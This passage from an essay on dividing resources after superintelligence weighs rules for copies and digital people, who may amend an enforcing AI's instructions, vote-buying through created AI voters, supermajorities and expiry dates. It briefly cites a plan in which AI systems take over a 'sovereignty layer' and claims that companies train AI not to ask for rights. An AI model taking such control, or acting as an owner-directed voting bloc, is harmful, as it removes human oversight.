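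Under this rule, people who had sold everything they could would be unable to afford children unless they had kept an unsellable core. Children of the rich would also start with more. Equal payouts would narrow that gap, but they would bring back part of the reward for copying, because a copy endowed with a tenth of the average holding would pay a tenth of the average levy and receive a full payout.

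A third option is to fix the total number of claims and reserve some for people not yet born. If population grew by 1% a year and each new person received a full share, a reserve of half of all resources would run out in about 70 years, leaving nothing for later generations. Smaller shares would make the reserve last longer, but people born later would start with less than the original owners.

Of these options, requiring creators to provide for the people they create does the most to discourage copying without leaving new people with nothing. But this rule does not settle who counts as a person. *How to make the future better* predicts that nearly all future beings will be digital, and that companies will train AI systems not to ask for rights so that they can keep owning them. A duty to provide for AI systems would give companies another reason to deny that the systems are people. The enforcer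 would have to consider the systems' claims without waiting for them to complain.

### Who may change the rules

Anyone who can change the enforcer's instructions can undo the equal division without buying any shares. *How to make the future better* describes what it considers the most obvious arrangement, in which the governing board of the project that builds superintelligence has the final say, including over changes to the system's constitution. A commenter under *On Owning Galaxies* sees a strong possibility that AI will follow its company's specification as the company intended, and doubts that the specification would simply tell it to obey the chief executive. Such a specification would offer some protection against one ambitious executive, but not against the people who can rewrite it.

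A small board would be cheap to bribe. If a levy cost large owners $100 trillion a year, as in the earlier example, they could pay five members of a nine-member board $1 trillion each to abolish it and recover the money in less than three weeks. Goldstein and Salib describe a theory of why a larger electorate helps. Leaders who need only a few supporters can keep them loyal with private favours, but leaders who need millions find it cheaper to provide things that benefit everyone.

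Secret ballots can stop people from buying votes, but not from creating new voters. Goldstein and Salib warn that if every AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could buy elections. They suggest denying votes to AI systems that merely follow their owners' orders, capping AI systems' combined share of the vote, or restricting their reproduction. Another suggestion is to require random variation in new AI systems' political views.

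Each remedy has problems. If AI systems deserve equal consideration, limiting their vote could leave most of the population with little say. Random variation would prevent a bloc of identical voters, but someone would have to decide which views to vary and by how much. The enforcer could also separate votes from shares, so that a new person received enough to live on immediately but could vote only after living independently for some time. Owners could still create voters well before an election.

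Goldstein and Salib would require more than an ordinary majority to change many such protections. A supermajority rule makes it harder for the rich to abolish a levy, but also harder for everyone else to raise it. If changing the rules takes 80% of the vote, a little over 20% can block any change. The requirement protects equality if people adopt it while holdings are equal, but if they waited until wealth was concentrated, it would protect an oligarchy.

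In the plan that Astral Codex Ten describes, AI systems take over a "sovereignty layer", which prevents coups and nuclear war, once people are very confident that the systems are aligned. Humans keep control of ordinary policy. An equal division could use a similar arrangement, in which people vote on the rate of the levy but no vote can abolish it, take someone's core or remove their right to leave.

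The permanent rules could still contain mistakes. One reader discussing *AI 2040 Plan A* argued that deep uncertainty about policy is a reason to favour plans that people can amend later. Goldstein and Salib similarly value democracy because voters who notice that things are going badly can reverse a bad policy without having known in advance what the best one was.

Requiring two votes 20 years apart to change a rule would still allow corrections but make manipulation harder. Experiments suggest the effect of a single conversation fades within months, so anyone trying to change the rules by persuasion would have to keep persuading people for two decades. The delay would be dangerous if a rule was causing serious harm, so the enforcer might need to let people suspend a rule quickly, even though replacing it would still take both votes.

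*How to make the future better* notes that voting systems are hard to change because any change shifts the balance of power. People might therefore want to test several systems in realistic simulations before adopting one, including simulations in which the largest owners try to capture the system.

### Expiry dates

*How to make the future better* supports requiring people to renew major laws after a set period, such as 20 years. It quotes Thomas Jefferson's letter to James Madison, which says that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation." It also gives the successful example of Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, which countries founded under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade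 countries other than the United States to join.

An expiry date could help with an equal division in the same way, because people who disagreed about the rules would not have to accept them forever. But its effect depends on what happens if people fail to renew a rule. If a levy ended automatically, its opponents would only need to block one renewal. With a renewal every 20 years and a 95% chance of success each time, the levy would have only an 8% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

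Expiry dates would be safer on transfers of property than on protections against concentrated power. A 20-year lease of a galaxy, for example, would end unless the owner renewed it. Voters could review the levy on fixed dates, but it would stay in force if they could not agree on a change.

*How to make the future better* also suggests measuring time by the amount of computation people have done. This makes sense if digital minds think so quickly that 20 calendar years feel like thousands to them. But if a law expired after a fixed amount of computation, whoever owned the most computers could make it expire sooner. The enforcer could avoid this by measuring a typical person's experience instead of total computation.

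### The fewest rules each view could accept

A follower of Nozick could accept an enforcer that prevented force and fraud, upheld contracts and corrected past thefts. The enforcer would also have to apply Nozick's limit on acquisitions that leave others worse off. Mack's additional limit would stop owners from using their property to strand or disable other people. These rules would still allow inequality from luck and unequal growth, but they would give the rich less reason to try to change the rules.

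Followers of Rawls and Meade would add a levy larger than the growth gap, paid out in a form that increases what people own. They would also need strong protection for voting. They could do without a ban on selling, and perhaps without a cap, because the levy would gradually reduce large fortunes whatever their source. Their rules depend most on good administration, since someone has to set the rate, value the property and resist pressure to abolish the levy.

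Supporters of unsellable shares need at least a core of each share that people cannot sell, pledge or sign away through disguised contracts. A tiny core is enough to protect people's lifespans, but preventing concentrated power requires a large core and a levy or cap on the machines that people build with the rest.

These views would conflict less if the original division included the conditions. Nozick objects to taxing what people already own, but someone who receives a galaxy with a 2% levy attached has never owned it without the levy. The same reasoning applies to a core that was never for sale. Nozick could ask what right anyone had to attach conditions to unowned galaxies, but the same question applies to a division without conditions, because the enforcer would still be excluding everyone else from each owner's galaxies.
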